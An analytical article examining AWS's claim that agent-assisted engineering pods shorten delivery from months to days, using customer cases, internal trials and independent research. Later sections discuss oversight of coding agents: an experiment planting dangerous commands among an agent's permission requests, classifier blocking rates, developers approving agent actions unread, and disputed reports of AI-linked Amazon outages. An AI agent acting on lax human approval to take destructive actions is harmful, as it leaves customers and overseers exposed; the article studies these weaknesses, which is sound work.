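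By Wang's account, AI played a modest part in the development work. Coding assistants helped the team learn unfamiliar software and write routine code. They also cut the time needed to write tests from hours or days to minutes, though people still had to check the tests. Wang advised against leaving an assistant unsupervised after giving it a prompt. AWS also credits its Professional Services Delivery Agent with some of the work, so agents may have done more than Wang described. Even so, the project is better evidence of what a small team of specialists can do in eight weeks than of what they can do by directing agents.

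### How the league checked the answers

The agent took its figures from the league's database, which made it less likely to make up statistics. Before release, analysts tested it on possible questions. Band said there were thousands of questions, while Butler said hundreds. The analysts rated 90% of the answers "directionally approved", meaning that a fantasy expert would broadly agree with the advice. The league's lawyers and its AI council also had to approve the product, and the team restricted it to fantasy football so that nobody could use it for betting advice.

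The team also recorded each step the agent took. When someone asked for the best wide receiver to pick up in week 10, the agent gave a good answer that passed every check, but it used 1.3 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It had looked up every wide receiver in the league, although a fan would consider perhaps ten. Checking only the answers would not have revealed this problem, which could have made the agent slow and expensive on a busy Sunday. The team then limited how much data the agent could request.

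Band reported that fans asked 10,000 questions in the first month without a single incident in the logs or in reports from users. Band seems to have meant incidents such as the assistant straying into betting, rather than poor answers. If the analysts' 90% pass rate also held for real questions, about 1,000 answers would have failed their review. The team had launched without a way to collect users' feedback, so a fan who lost a game because of bad advice had no easy way to report it.

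The team also postponed features that would let the assistant show fans their earlier conversations and adapt to their preferences. The software switched to a second language model when the main one had too many requests, which cut refused requests by 90% on launch day. Butler acknowledged that the team would have to replace this arrangement, because nobody could predict which model would answer a given question. These are reasonable compromises for a game, but an insurer could not launch a claims system as lightly, because a wrong answer might leave an injured customer waiting for money.

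Band also hoped that the assistant would raise the analysts' output tenfold by drafting the short commentaries they write for the league's website. The evidence shown on stage was a pair of commentaries on the same running back, one written by the assistant and one by a human analyst. Both gave the player's main statistics, but the assistant's left out the yards he gained after contact and added how often tacklers missed him. Band still wanted analysts involved because software might lack recent news, such as a team's dismissal of its coach.

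### NFL IQ

Brantley's other example, NFL IQ, answers fans' questions about the off-season, such as whom a team might choose in the draft. It runs on Amazon Quick and uses the same data as the league's dashboards. AWS's *How NFL Next Gen Stats Built the NFL IQ AI Assistant* describes how staff built the assistant but not how long it took. They added one data source at a time to check how well the model used it and whether it improved the answers. They also included written definitions of the statistics, which helped the system choose between sources.

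This is a sensible way to test an assistant, because if the answers get worse, the newest source is the likely cause. But AWS gives no accuracy figure and does not mention forward-deployed engineers. Brantley said that engagement from fans and broadcasters was "measurable from day one", but gave no measurement for either product.

### Cox Automotive

Cox Automotive sells software and services to the car trade and owns Autotrader and Kelley Blue Book. AWS's *How Cox Automotive launched AI agents at scale using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reports that the company considered 57 ideas for agents and put 17 systems into production in less than a year. The results come from projects at different stages:

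| Project | Reported result | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FleetMate, which estimates repairs to commercial vehicles | 30 minutes per complex estimate, down from 8–48 hours | In production |
| Automated messages from dealers to car buyers | More than three times the response rate | Pilot with a small sample |
| An unnamed internal process | 17,000 working hours saved | Projection from a pilot |

FleetMate's half-hour estimates are 16 times faster than those that took eight hours and 96 times faster than those that took 48. Cox Automotive uses the slower baseline in its own account, comparing "two days" with under 30 minutes. It also called the system built in four days "production-ready", while AWS called it an initial version. AWS does not give an error rate for the faster estimates, which would be of little use if mechanics had to redo them.

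AWS published these results before it launched the unit, and Cox's own employees seem to have done most of the work. Kazuya's *Cox Automotive's Blueprint for Agentic AI on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* transcribes a talk in which two of the company's architects described how the effort began. In July 2025, Cox's chief product officer asked for five new agent products by Labor Day, about five and a half weeks away. Five teams with little or no experience building agents each took on one product, and three of the products reached production. The company had early access to AgentCore, AWS's set of components for running agents, and worked closely with AWS on it.

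*How Cox Automotive Leaders Used an AI Sprint to Accelerate Product Development* (McClure, 2026), an article promoting Cox as an employer, quotes a director who credited "internal talent". The teams wrote detailed requirements before using AI to build faster, much as AI-DLC recommends. They reviewed the specifications before development began, then examined the code and tested whether the software worked as they intended.

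One of the products answers car buyers' messages on a dealer's behalf. An earlier version drafted a message when an employee clicked a button, but more than half of enquiries arrive after hours, when no employees are working. The new version replies without human approval. Cox relies instead on controls set in advance, according to Kazuya's transcript. Staff try to make the assistant misbehave before each phase of its release, a second language model grades its answers, and there are hard limits on the cost and length of a conversation.

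Mitchell named Cox as a customer where FDEs had worked, so AWS's engineers may have helped with some of these systems or joined later. But none of the published results can be credited to them. AWS attributes Cox's move from "months" to "days" to AgentCore, which any AWS customer can use without a pod.

### The other customers

Amazon has not described its projects for the National Basketball Association, Ricoh or Southwest Airlines, and no case study of their work with the unit seems to be public.

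The announcement also mentions three older projects, which Amazon credits to the Innovation Center. The centre helped BMW reduce service disruptions across its fleet of 23 million connected vehicles, but Amazon does not say by how much. It helped the manufacturer Jabil build an assistant for factory workers, for which Amazon reports no result. It also helped Lyft resolve drivers' support issues 87% faster, so an issue that used to take an hour would take about eight minutes. Amazon does not say how Lyft measured this or whether drivers had to contact support again. These results come from AWS, as do those for the centre's work for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

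AWS could have reported the unit's first results at re:Invent in December 2026, five months after the launch, but the unit's main news there was the competency for partner firms. In an interview, Simoneau, the head of its physical AI work, talked about customers' labour shortages and preparing machines for safe use, but Stevens's report of the interview includes no customer names or results.

### What a supplier's best cases can show

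NFL Fantasy AI shows that a small team can release an agent to paying customers within eight weeks if the data is in good order and mistakes have minor consequences. But one success isn't enough to estimate how likely another company is to do the same.

AWS could choose which success stories to publish from the Innovation Center's 1,000 or more customers. If only one in a hundred had an outstanding result, AWS would still have had at least ten to publish. The customers it chose were also unusually well prepared. Cox, for example, began moving most of its computing to AWS in 2018 and had a team working on generative AI from early 2023. A company whose records are spread across 20 incompatible systems would probably need longer.

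Customers may have their own reasons to praise a supplier. AWS is the official cloud and AI provider for the league's player-tracking data, and executives rarely benefit from calling a project they approved a disappointment. Cox's architects are more convincing than most because they reported that two of their five products missed the deadline.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without AWS's engineers. FleetMate's before-and-after estimates may show that the software helped, but not that another team would have built it more slowly. Cox comes closest to a comparison, since its own teams put three products into production in less time than a pod's 45 days. The products and companies are too different to conclude that a pod adds nothing, but the example shows that a capable customer can sometimes match the pods' schedule without one.

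AWS could get better evidence from its own records. For all engagements that began in a given quarter, including those that failed, it could report how many reached production within 45 days and how many of those systems were still in use six months later. Vasquez told Quartz (2026) that customers always talk about speed, and these figures would show whether systems delivered quickly stay in use. Because demand for pods exceeds supply, AWS could also randomly select which equally suitable customers get a pod first and compare them with those who have to wait.

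## Does the evidence support "months to days"?

AWS has not published how long its pods' engagements take, so nobody outside the company can test the claim directly. The only customer quoted in Amazon's announcement, the NFL's Gary Brantley, spoke of "weeks". The best available evidence comes from trials on Amazon's own software teams, an account from AWS's consulting arm and independent research on AI in software development. It shows that agents can cut the time for a single feature from weeks to days or hours, but it does not show an organisation getting a whole new system into production in days when that used to take months.

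### The Bedrock rebuild

AWS described three internal trials in June 2026, the month it announced the unit. In the first, six senior engineers rebuilt the engine that runs language models on Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS, the original estimate was 30 developers for 12 to 18 months, and the six delivered the project in 76 days.

Six people worked on the rebuild for 76 days, or about two and a half months, which comes to about 15 developer-months of labour. The estimate was 360 to 540 developer-months, 24 to 36 times as much. Calendar time, which is what AWS promises to cut for customers, fell only by a factor of five to seven.

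Both ratios rely on an estimate, because nobody did the work the old way. Liguori said the estimate included moving customers and models to the new engine, while the 76 days seem to cover only building it. The six-person team included two distinguished engineers, who hold one of Amazon's highest technical ranks. A group like that might have beaten the estimate without AI, partly because six people spend less time coordinating than 30. AWS reported no similar team working without agents, so readers can't separate the agents' contribution from the engineers'.

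AWS also says each engineer became about 20 times as productive. That figure is based on commits, or saved sets of code changes, which rose from two per developer per week to 40. AWS adjusted the count for team size and the complexity of the code, but it does not mention adjusting for the size of each commit. Working with agents can make commits smaller. Tim Cochran, who helped Amazon's teams adopt AI before leaving to co-found a startup, said in *Lessons from Transforming Teams to AI Native Workflows* (2026) that many teams began making one small change per prompt. A developer who used to save a week's work in two commits might now save the same work in ten.

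AWS's other measure, lines of code, has a similar weakness. AWS says the team shipped more lines in five months than in the previous ten years. But it also says that a Bedrock team kept agents' comments in the code as a kind of memory for later agents, and those comments may have added to the total.

### Ten days at Prime Video

In the second trial, six engineers from Prime Video's financial systems team spent ten days in one room working on a ten-year-old payments system, according to Kiro's website. They made 556 commits, 5.8 times the baseline of 96, and cut the estimate for the whole project from 90 weeks to 24, a factor of 3.75. Liguori acknowledged that the 24 weeks was a revised forecast, and AWS does not say whether the team met it.

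The team attributed its gain to three factors, each a 1.5-fold improvement: agents sped up routine work, engineers concentrated on work that needed judgement, and agents gave them instant access to knowledge about the system. Multiplied together, these come to about 3.4, which is close to the improvement in the forecast but well below the rise in commits. This suggests that the commit count exaggerated the team's progress.

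Much of the gain in concentration came from the engineers having no other projects, few meetings and no on-call duties. Without the concentration factor, the other two come to 2.25. A pod may have similar conditions because it works with one customer at a time, but the customer's own engineers usually have other systems to look after.

The figures also leave out the three weeks a senior engineer spent preparing the tasks. Adding those 15 working days to the sprint's 60 engineer-days would lower the gain in commits from 5.8 times to about 4.6 times. The fairest number is probably between the two, since the baseline period presumably included some planning too.

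### Which Stores teams gained 4.5 times?

The third trial is more relevant to an ordinary company, because Amazon did not pick the engineers for their ability. Its retail arm, Amazon Stores, followed more than 50 teams for most of a year as they worked through their normal backlogs. It compared the number of features each team released per sprint with that team's own past, which is closer to what customers receive than a count of commits. AWS reported a median gain of 4.5 times, with some teams exceeding ten.

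Liguori said the median covered only the stronger half of the teams in the pilot, and that the other half gained less than threefold. AWS's post reads as if the median covered every team. If Liguori is right, the typical team in the whole pilot gained roughly threefold.

AWS describes an experiment in which half the teams kept their existing approaches and half used workflows adapted to AI, but it also does not say who decided which teams would change. If Amazon assigned them at random, the result is good evidence that the new practices work, but teams that volunteered may already have had better managers or cleaner code. Liguori's account would also fit a study that ranked the teams by results and then looked at what the best ones did differently.

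Deepak Singh, an AWS vice-president, also described a similarly wide spread in SiliconANGLE's *AI-native software development requires a new engineering model* (2026). He said some teams gain 15% to 30% while others gain three to ten times with the same tools. A customer that buys the tools, or hires a pod to teach its staff, can't know in advance which result it will get.

A team can also release more features without finishing each one sooner. Suppose a team used to start two features and release both two weeks later. With several agents working at once, it might start nine and release them all after two weeks. Its output would be 4.5 times as high, but each feature would still take two weeks to reach users.

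Some Stores teams did shorten the wait for new features. AWS says one team now ships them in an afternoon instead of two weeks. But that team was adding to a system it already ran, with data connections and permissions in place. A pod has to set these up at a company it may never have worked with.

A new product takes longer even inside Amazon. Sivasubramanian, AWS's head of agentic AI, told GeekWire that about six engineers built the desktop version of Amazon Quick. They started in late January 2026, had 200 colleagues using it after six weeks and released it publicly on 28 April, three months after they began. The team skipped much of Amazon's usual paperwork, which Sivasubramanian's division now often does only after building a prototype.

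### The Professional Services account

AWS's consulting arm, Professional Services, makes the same claim as the new unit. Vasquez wrote in AWS's account that Professional Services had shortened its engagements "from months to days" by adopting the habits of Amazon's frontier teams. Agents also run security checks while they build, rather than at the end of a phase.

This explains how an engagement could become shorter, but Vasquez did not say how many engagements she was describing or how long any of them took before or after the change. AWS runs AI-DLC workshops that last two to five days, but it offers production work as a separate engagement for customers who are ready to go further.

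The post includes one customer's figures. Matt McKeever, a technology chief at the legal information company LexisNexis Legal & Professional, used the Professional Services Delivery Agent and Kiro on a project to keep services running if one of AWS's regions fails. He said the tools cut weeks of work on the project's task list to hours and "accelerated code delivery by 60%". If that means coding took 60% less time, a ten-week job would take four weeks. If it means code arrived 1.6 times as fast, the job would take a little over six. Either saving would be valuable, but the job would still take weeks rather than days.

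### What independent researchers have found

The best-known independent result is now mainly of historical interest because the AI tools used are far out of date. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

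METR (2026) has since reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

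METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, where the measured gain would be largest. METR also struggled to measure time when developers ran several agents at once, as frontier teams do.

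METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that did not need one. Even the lower figures may be too high, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

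The research most relevant to AWS's claim follows software from the first commit to release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, drawing on records of when they used AI. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% once developers added interactive agents and 180% once they added autonomous ones. But the increases were smaller closer to release. MIT Sloan reported that the developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases.

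Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, extra AI work would be useless without more human work, and higher values mean that one can more easily replace the other, so a value of 0.25 means that people are still hard to replace in the later steps. They also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

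AWS could fairly reply that most of these developers had not reorganised their work as its frontier teams have. The Stores trial supports this, because the teams in it increased their releases by much more than 30%. But the GitHub results are a strong reason not to treat the commit counts from Bedrock and Prime Video as measures of delivery.

Faster delivery can also bring more failures, and a system that reaches production quickly and then fails has not saved its owner much time. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found in 2024 that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput, the amount of software teams release, and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers, the link with throughput had turned positive, but the link with stability was still negative (Harvey and DeBellis,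 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). These are correlations, so AI may not have caused the changes in throughput or stability.

More recent company data also show more code without a matching fall in effort. Spotify more than doubled the code changes it accepted each month, then had to review its quality controls and change how it tests software and reverses faulty releases (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). In a survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. Developers may notice savings less once they take them for granted, so the drop doesn't prove that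 the tools became less useful.

None of this research tests a pod. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that almost all the studies it reviewed examine individual developers using one assistant, and that few examine a person directing a team of agents.

### Why faster coding saves less time than it seems

Sivasubramanian has a personal example of months of work becoming days. He told GeekWire that he used Kiro to rebuild a piece of AWS infrastructure that he and another engineer had spent four months writing nearly 20 years earlier. For four nights he guided the agent through each step. On the fifth he gave it a proper specification and a way to test its own work, and it finished in about two hours. But he never released the new version, so the five nights did not include the work of putting it into production.

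That work can take most of a project's time. Suppose the insurer's claims system would take 100 working days without agents, 30 of them for coding. The figures are invented, and for simplicity each step starts when the previous one ends.

| Step | Without agents | With coding ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Agree what the system should do | 10 days | 10 days |
| Get access to the data | 20 days | 20 days |
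| Write the code | 30 days | 3 days |
| Pass the security review | 15 days | 15 days |
| Check the system on live claims | 10 days | 10 days |
| Train staff and go live | 15 days | 15 days |
| **Total** | **100 days** | **73 days** |

If coding takes up 30 days of a 100-day project, doing it ten times faster shortens the project to 73 days. Even if the agents wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 70 days.

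Much of the remaining time is waiting. The manager responsible for the billing database has to decide whether the new system may read it, perhaps after asking a lawyer, and then someone has to set up the permissions. The security reviewers have other projects to review. The insurer can train only a few claims handlers at a time because the rest have to keep handling claims. The check on live claims has to last long enough for a representative mix of claims to arrive, no matter how quickly the software can sort them.

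Google DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes the same problem, a backlog of code awaiting manual security review. DORA expects most organisations to slow down at first, as AWS tells teams to expect, but it can't predict for how long.

People at Amazon give similar examples. Cochran described a change that took five days to code and one day to review. If coding drops to an hour, the review still takes a day and makes up nearly all of the total time. Liguori described products that once took 9 to 12 months to build and now take one or two. If the company still spends two months deciding whether to build a product and two more approving its launch, the total falls from 13–16 months to five or six. Building becomes six to nine times faster, but the whole process, from decision to launch, becomes only about 2.6 times faster.

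Sivasubramanian told GeekWire that waiting four or five days for his approval can add as much as 10% to a team's schedule. That implies schedules of about 40 to 50 days, close to the pods' 45 days, in a division that has already reorganised its work around agents.

A pod may shorten some of the waiting. People can settle questions immediately in AI-DLC's group sessions, and the unit's own security engineers can review a system while the pod builds it. A customer that has committed to a 45-day schedule also has a reason to handle the pod's requests first. If all this halved the time for the other steps, the insurer's project would take 38 days. To finish in ten days, the insurer would have to make every other step ten times faster too.

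The insurer could also request access to its data and begin its security checks before the pod arrived. This would shorten the engagement, but it would bring the launch forward only if the project would otherwise have been idle during that time. A customer comparing AWS's promise with its own past projects should therefore measure both from the day it decided to build the system.

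## Can five or six engineers supervise that much agent work?

The faster agents write code, the more of it people have to check. AWS has not published the number of commits per engineer for its pods, so the following hypothetical calculation uses one number from its Bedrock trial, in which six engineers each made about 40 commits a week, up from two.

At that rate, six engineers make 240 commits a week. If each works 40 hours, the team also has 240 hours to spend.

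| Time to review one commit | Review hours per week | Share of the team's time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | A quarter |
| 30 minutes | 120 | Half |
| 1 hour | 240 | All of it |

When each engineer made two commits a week, reviewing them at an hour each would have taken the team 12 hours a week, or 5% of its time.

Adding engineers doesn't reduce the share of time each one spends reviewing agent work, because each new engineer brings another 40 commits. That share depends on how much agent work each person directs. If an engineer's agents ran every night, eight commits would be waiting each working morning, and reading them at half an hour each would take four hours.

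The real burden could be lighter, since developers who use agents often save their work in smaller pieces, but it could also be much heavier. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who reported that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after agents arrived. Reading that much code at 400 lines an hour would take 25 to 50 hours. Another developer in the same research described a backlog because agents produced code faster than people could review it.

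### Ways to read less code

Automated tests can check every commit without taking up an engineer's time. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, takes rules from the written requirements and checks whether the program follows each one in hundreds of randomly generated cases. One of the insurer's rules might be that every claim ends up in exactly one queue. Random claims would soon expose a program that lost any claim without an amount. But tests made from the requirements repeat any mistake in them, such as a missing rule about leaks.

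Engineers can also review designs instead of lines of code, which takes far less time. Some Amazon teams now spend their code reviews on architecture and on how the parts of a system exchange data, according to Kiro's website. A project with three units of work might have 27 approval gates. If all six engineers met for an hour at each, they would use 162 engineer-hours, about a tenth of the pod's time over 32 working days.

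In the invented insurance project, reviewing the design was enough to stop the sorting system from getting access to the payments database, but it would not have exposed code that departed from an approved design. People who read only designs also know the code less well. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. After a pod leaves, a customer's engineers could also have to extend code they don't understand well, although they would probably still have an agent to help.

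A team can also use AI to review AI's work, with mixed results so far. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems than developers without such reviews, but a similar number of serious ones, and they saved no time. One explanation is that the AI's comments drew their attention to whatever it had noticed. The same paper describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Developers acted on many of the AI's comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and the average request took longer to close.

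*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite position, that coding agents now supersede human inspection. Supporters of this view only need to show that an AI reviewer catches more than a tired engineer does, not that it catches everything. There is good evidence that an AI reviewer does better for some kinds of checking.

### How good is the work before anyone checks it?

A pod could safely skip most of the reviewing if its agents' work were nearly always right. Tests from late 2026 suggest that the work is improving very quickly but is not yet that reliable.

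Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work and graded them against the standard it expects of its employees. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65%.

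Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to rely on their first attempts, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in an AI reviewer.

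Work that scores 82% may save less time than it seems to, because someone has to find the missing 18%, which can mean checking everything. Epoch's tasks differ from a pod's, though. They are less like coding than like the parts of a pod's work that tests can't check, such as deciding what a claims system should do.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client who accepted all of Fable 5.2's projects without checking them would get substandard work about three times in five. But the best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in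 October 2025, so pods may soon have far fewer mistakes to find.

Reviewing won't necessarily get easier as agents make fewer mistakes. A reviewer who finds a fault in every second document expects to find one in the next, but a reviewer who has just read 50 good documents in a row is tempted to approve the next one unread.

### Why people stop looking

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that measured something close to it in 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, where the agent asked for permission before it acted. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's requests.

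Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier built to block risky actions stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught just six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was promoting the classifier when it published these figures. The testers also had little to lose by approving a bad command in someone else's test project, and an engineer with access to a bank's live systems would presumably take more care. But low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same at the start of a session as at the end.

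People seem to pay more attention to plans than to requests for single actions. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Part of the gap must come from routine requests, such as running a test, which are rarely wrong. Still, the gap is a reason to have people approve a plan before an agent carries it out, as AI-DLC does, and to leave most small permissions to software. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

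Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This matters because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions this way, so a warning about the risks may not be enough to change the habit.

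The survey relied on developers' self-reports, and Wu and colleagues did not try to make the sample representative. It does suggest how supervision might vary within a pod. The freedom developers gave their agents varied more between developers than between kinds of work. A customer's protection could therefore depend on which engineers AWS sends, unless the pod agrees on common rules.

Most of the developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. AWS's Liguori described similar strain among Amazon's engineers, who switch between several agents' tasks and sometimes stay up late perfecting instructions for an overnight run. Wu and colleagues reviewed earlier research that found people monitor automation less closely when busy with something else and pay less attention to a warning each time it recurs. In another experiment, people with an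 AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. In the longest sessions, the agent worked for more than 40 minutes at a time. In a passage that The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted, Anthropic noted that Claude Code required approval for every action by default. Part of the shift may therefore come from users changing the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product, rather than from greater trust.

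This is more encouraging for a pod of senior engineers, who may supervise well by watching for trouble and stepping in, even if they approve fewer individual steps. But they can only interrupt an agent while they are watching it, so this approach doesn't work for overnight runs and gets harder as each engineer directs more agents.

### Reports of AI-related outages at Amazon

In early 2026, journalists linked AI coding tools to failures at Amazon itself, and the company disputed much of what they wrote.

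The first dispute concerned a February report in the Financial Times that AI coding tools had caused at least two AWS outages, according to GeekWire. One was a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 involving Kiro. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

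Amazon replied that the December interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. It said no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed a user's mistake in configuring access controls, which it said could have happened with any tool or none, and called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". It also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

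The second dispute was about Amazon's online shop. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the shop had four serious incidents in one week in March, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

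*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Treadwell also wanted senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reported that the extra controls would apply for 90 days to about 335 systems, including those for orders and payments.

Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated to one another and that none involved code written by AI. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the real fault was that its systems let one team's error spread too far. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review and said AWS was not involved in the incidents. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected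 some of its initial claims.

The reported sign-off rule for junior engineers therefore remains in dispute, while Amazon itself announced the peer-review rule for production access.

Even if Amazon's account is right, both cases are relevant to pods, because reading AI-written code would have prevented neither. In the first, somebody had set up permissions wrongly, and in the second, an engineer trusted advice based on an old document. A pod has to set up permissions in unfamiliar systems, and its agents learn about the business from the customer's documents, some of which will be out of date. The customer's staff might spot an obsolete rule at once, but a newly arrived engineer probably wouldn't.

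### The case for reviewing together

A pod's engineers are experienced but new to the customer's business. The customer's staff know the business, but many will be new to working with agents. AWS therefore has both groups examine the agents' plans and results together.

Some evidence suggests that it helps to have people on the team who know the business. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A language model read each session and rated how well the person understood the task. It also rated whether the session succeeded, using evidence such as passing tests.

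Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, while sessions by people with intermediate or greater expertise met it 28% to 33% of the time. Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. As an example of an expert at the task, Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a program must enforce.

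By the same definition, a pod's engineers could begin as novices at sorting insurance claims, even after years of building AWS's services. The largest gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests the engineers don't need to become insurance experts. A few days with the claims handlers might get them much of the way to intermediate. The finding is only a correlation, though, and the model may have rated people as more expert because their sessions were going well.

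The two groups can also catch different mistakes. The engineer knew to ask about the faulty repair to "BI" but needed the answer from the handlers, who would probably never have looked at the test.

### How a deadline can erode it

Joint review depends on the right people attending, but someone like a claims manager also has regular work to do. In the first week, the manager may have set aside whole afternoons for the project. By the sixth, the pod may be two days behind, with the manager's own work piled up and three long documents from the agents awaiting approval. A single reply is enough to pass each approval gate. A pod that charges a fixed price also earns more if it spends less time checking.

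Even when everyone attends, the arrangement can fail if each group relies on the other to catch mistakes. The handlers may assume that AWS's engineers have checked the software, while the engineers assume that the handlers would have objected to a wrong rule. Employees who have never reviewed an agent's work may also hesitate to question a specialist from the company that built the tools. Liguori said that engineers early in their careers can find it harder to review an agent's code than to write it themselves, and a claims handler has even less practice.

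The experiments on attention add to the worry, since the testers who had already answered 50 requests were the least likely to notice a dangerous one, but those testers worked alone. A group that discusses a plan aloud may stay alert longer, or its members may defer to whoever speaks first. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor the survey by Wu and colleagues can show which is more likely.

A pod could make the work manageable by reviewing some commits more closely than others. If it gave an hour to the one commit in ten that affects permissions, payments or injured customers, and five minutes to each of the others, the 240 weekly commits would take 42 hours to review, less than a fifth of the team's time. Choosing the right tenth is difficult. An engineer would probably have given the first repair to "BI" five minutes, while a handler who knew that the abbreviation appeared in injury claims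 would have given it the hour. The customer's staff should therefore help choose which changes get the closer look.

The pod can also limit the harm from mistakes that nobody catches. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were firm limits, visible actions or actions that people can undo. The insurer could let the new system sort 5% of live claims at first, keep the old queues ready and have staff check for missorted injury claims. These steps also take time, and a pod that is running late will be tempted to cut them short.

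The pod could check whether people are still paying attention by repeating Anthropic's experiment on itself. An engineer could slip a few deliberate mistakes into copies of the documents awaiting approval, count how many the group found, and then correct them. If the reviewers caught nine out of ten in the second week but four out of ten in the sixth, the insurer would have good reason to postpone the launch.
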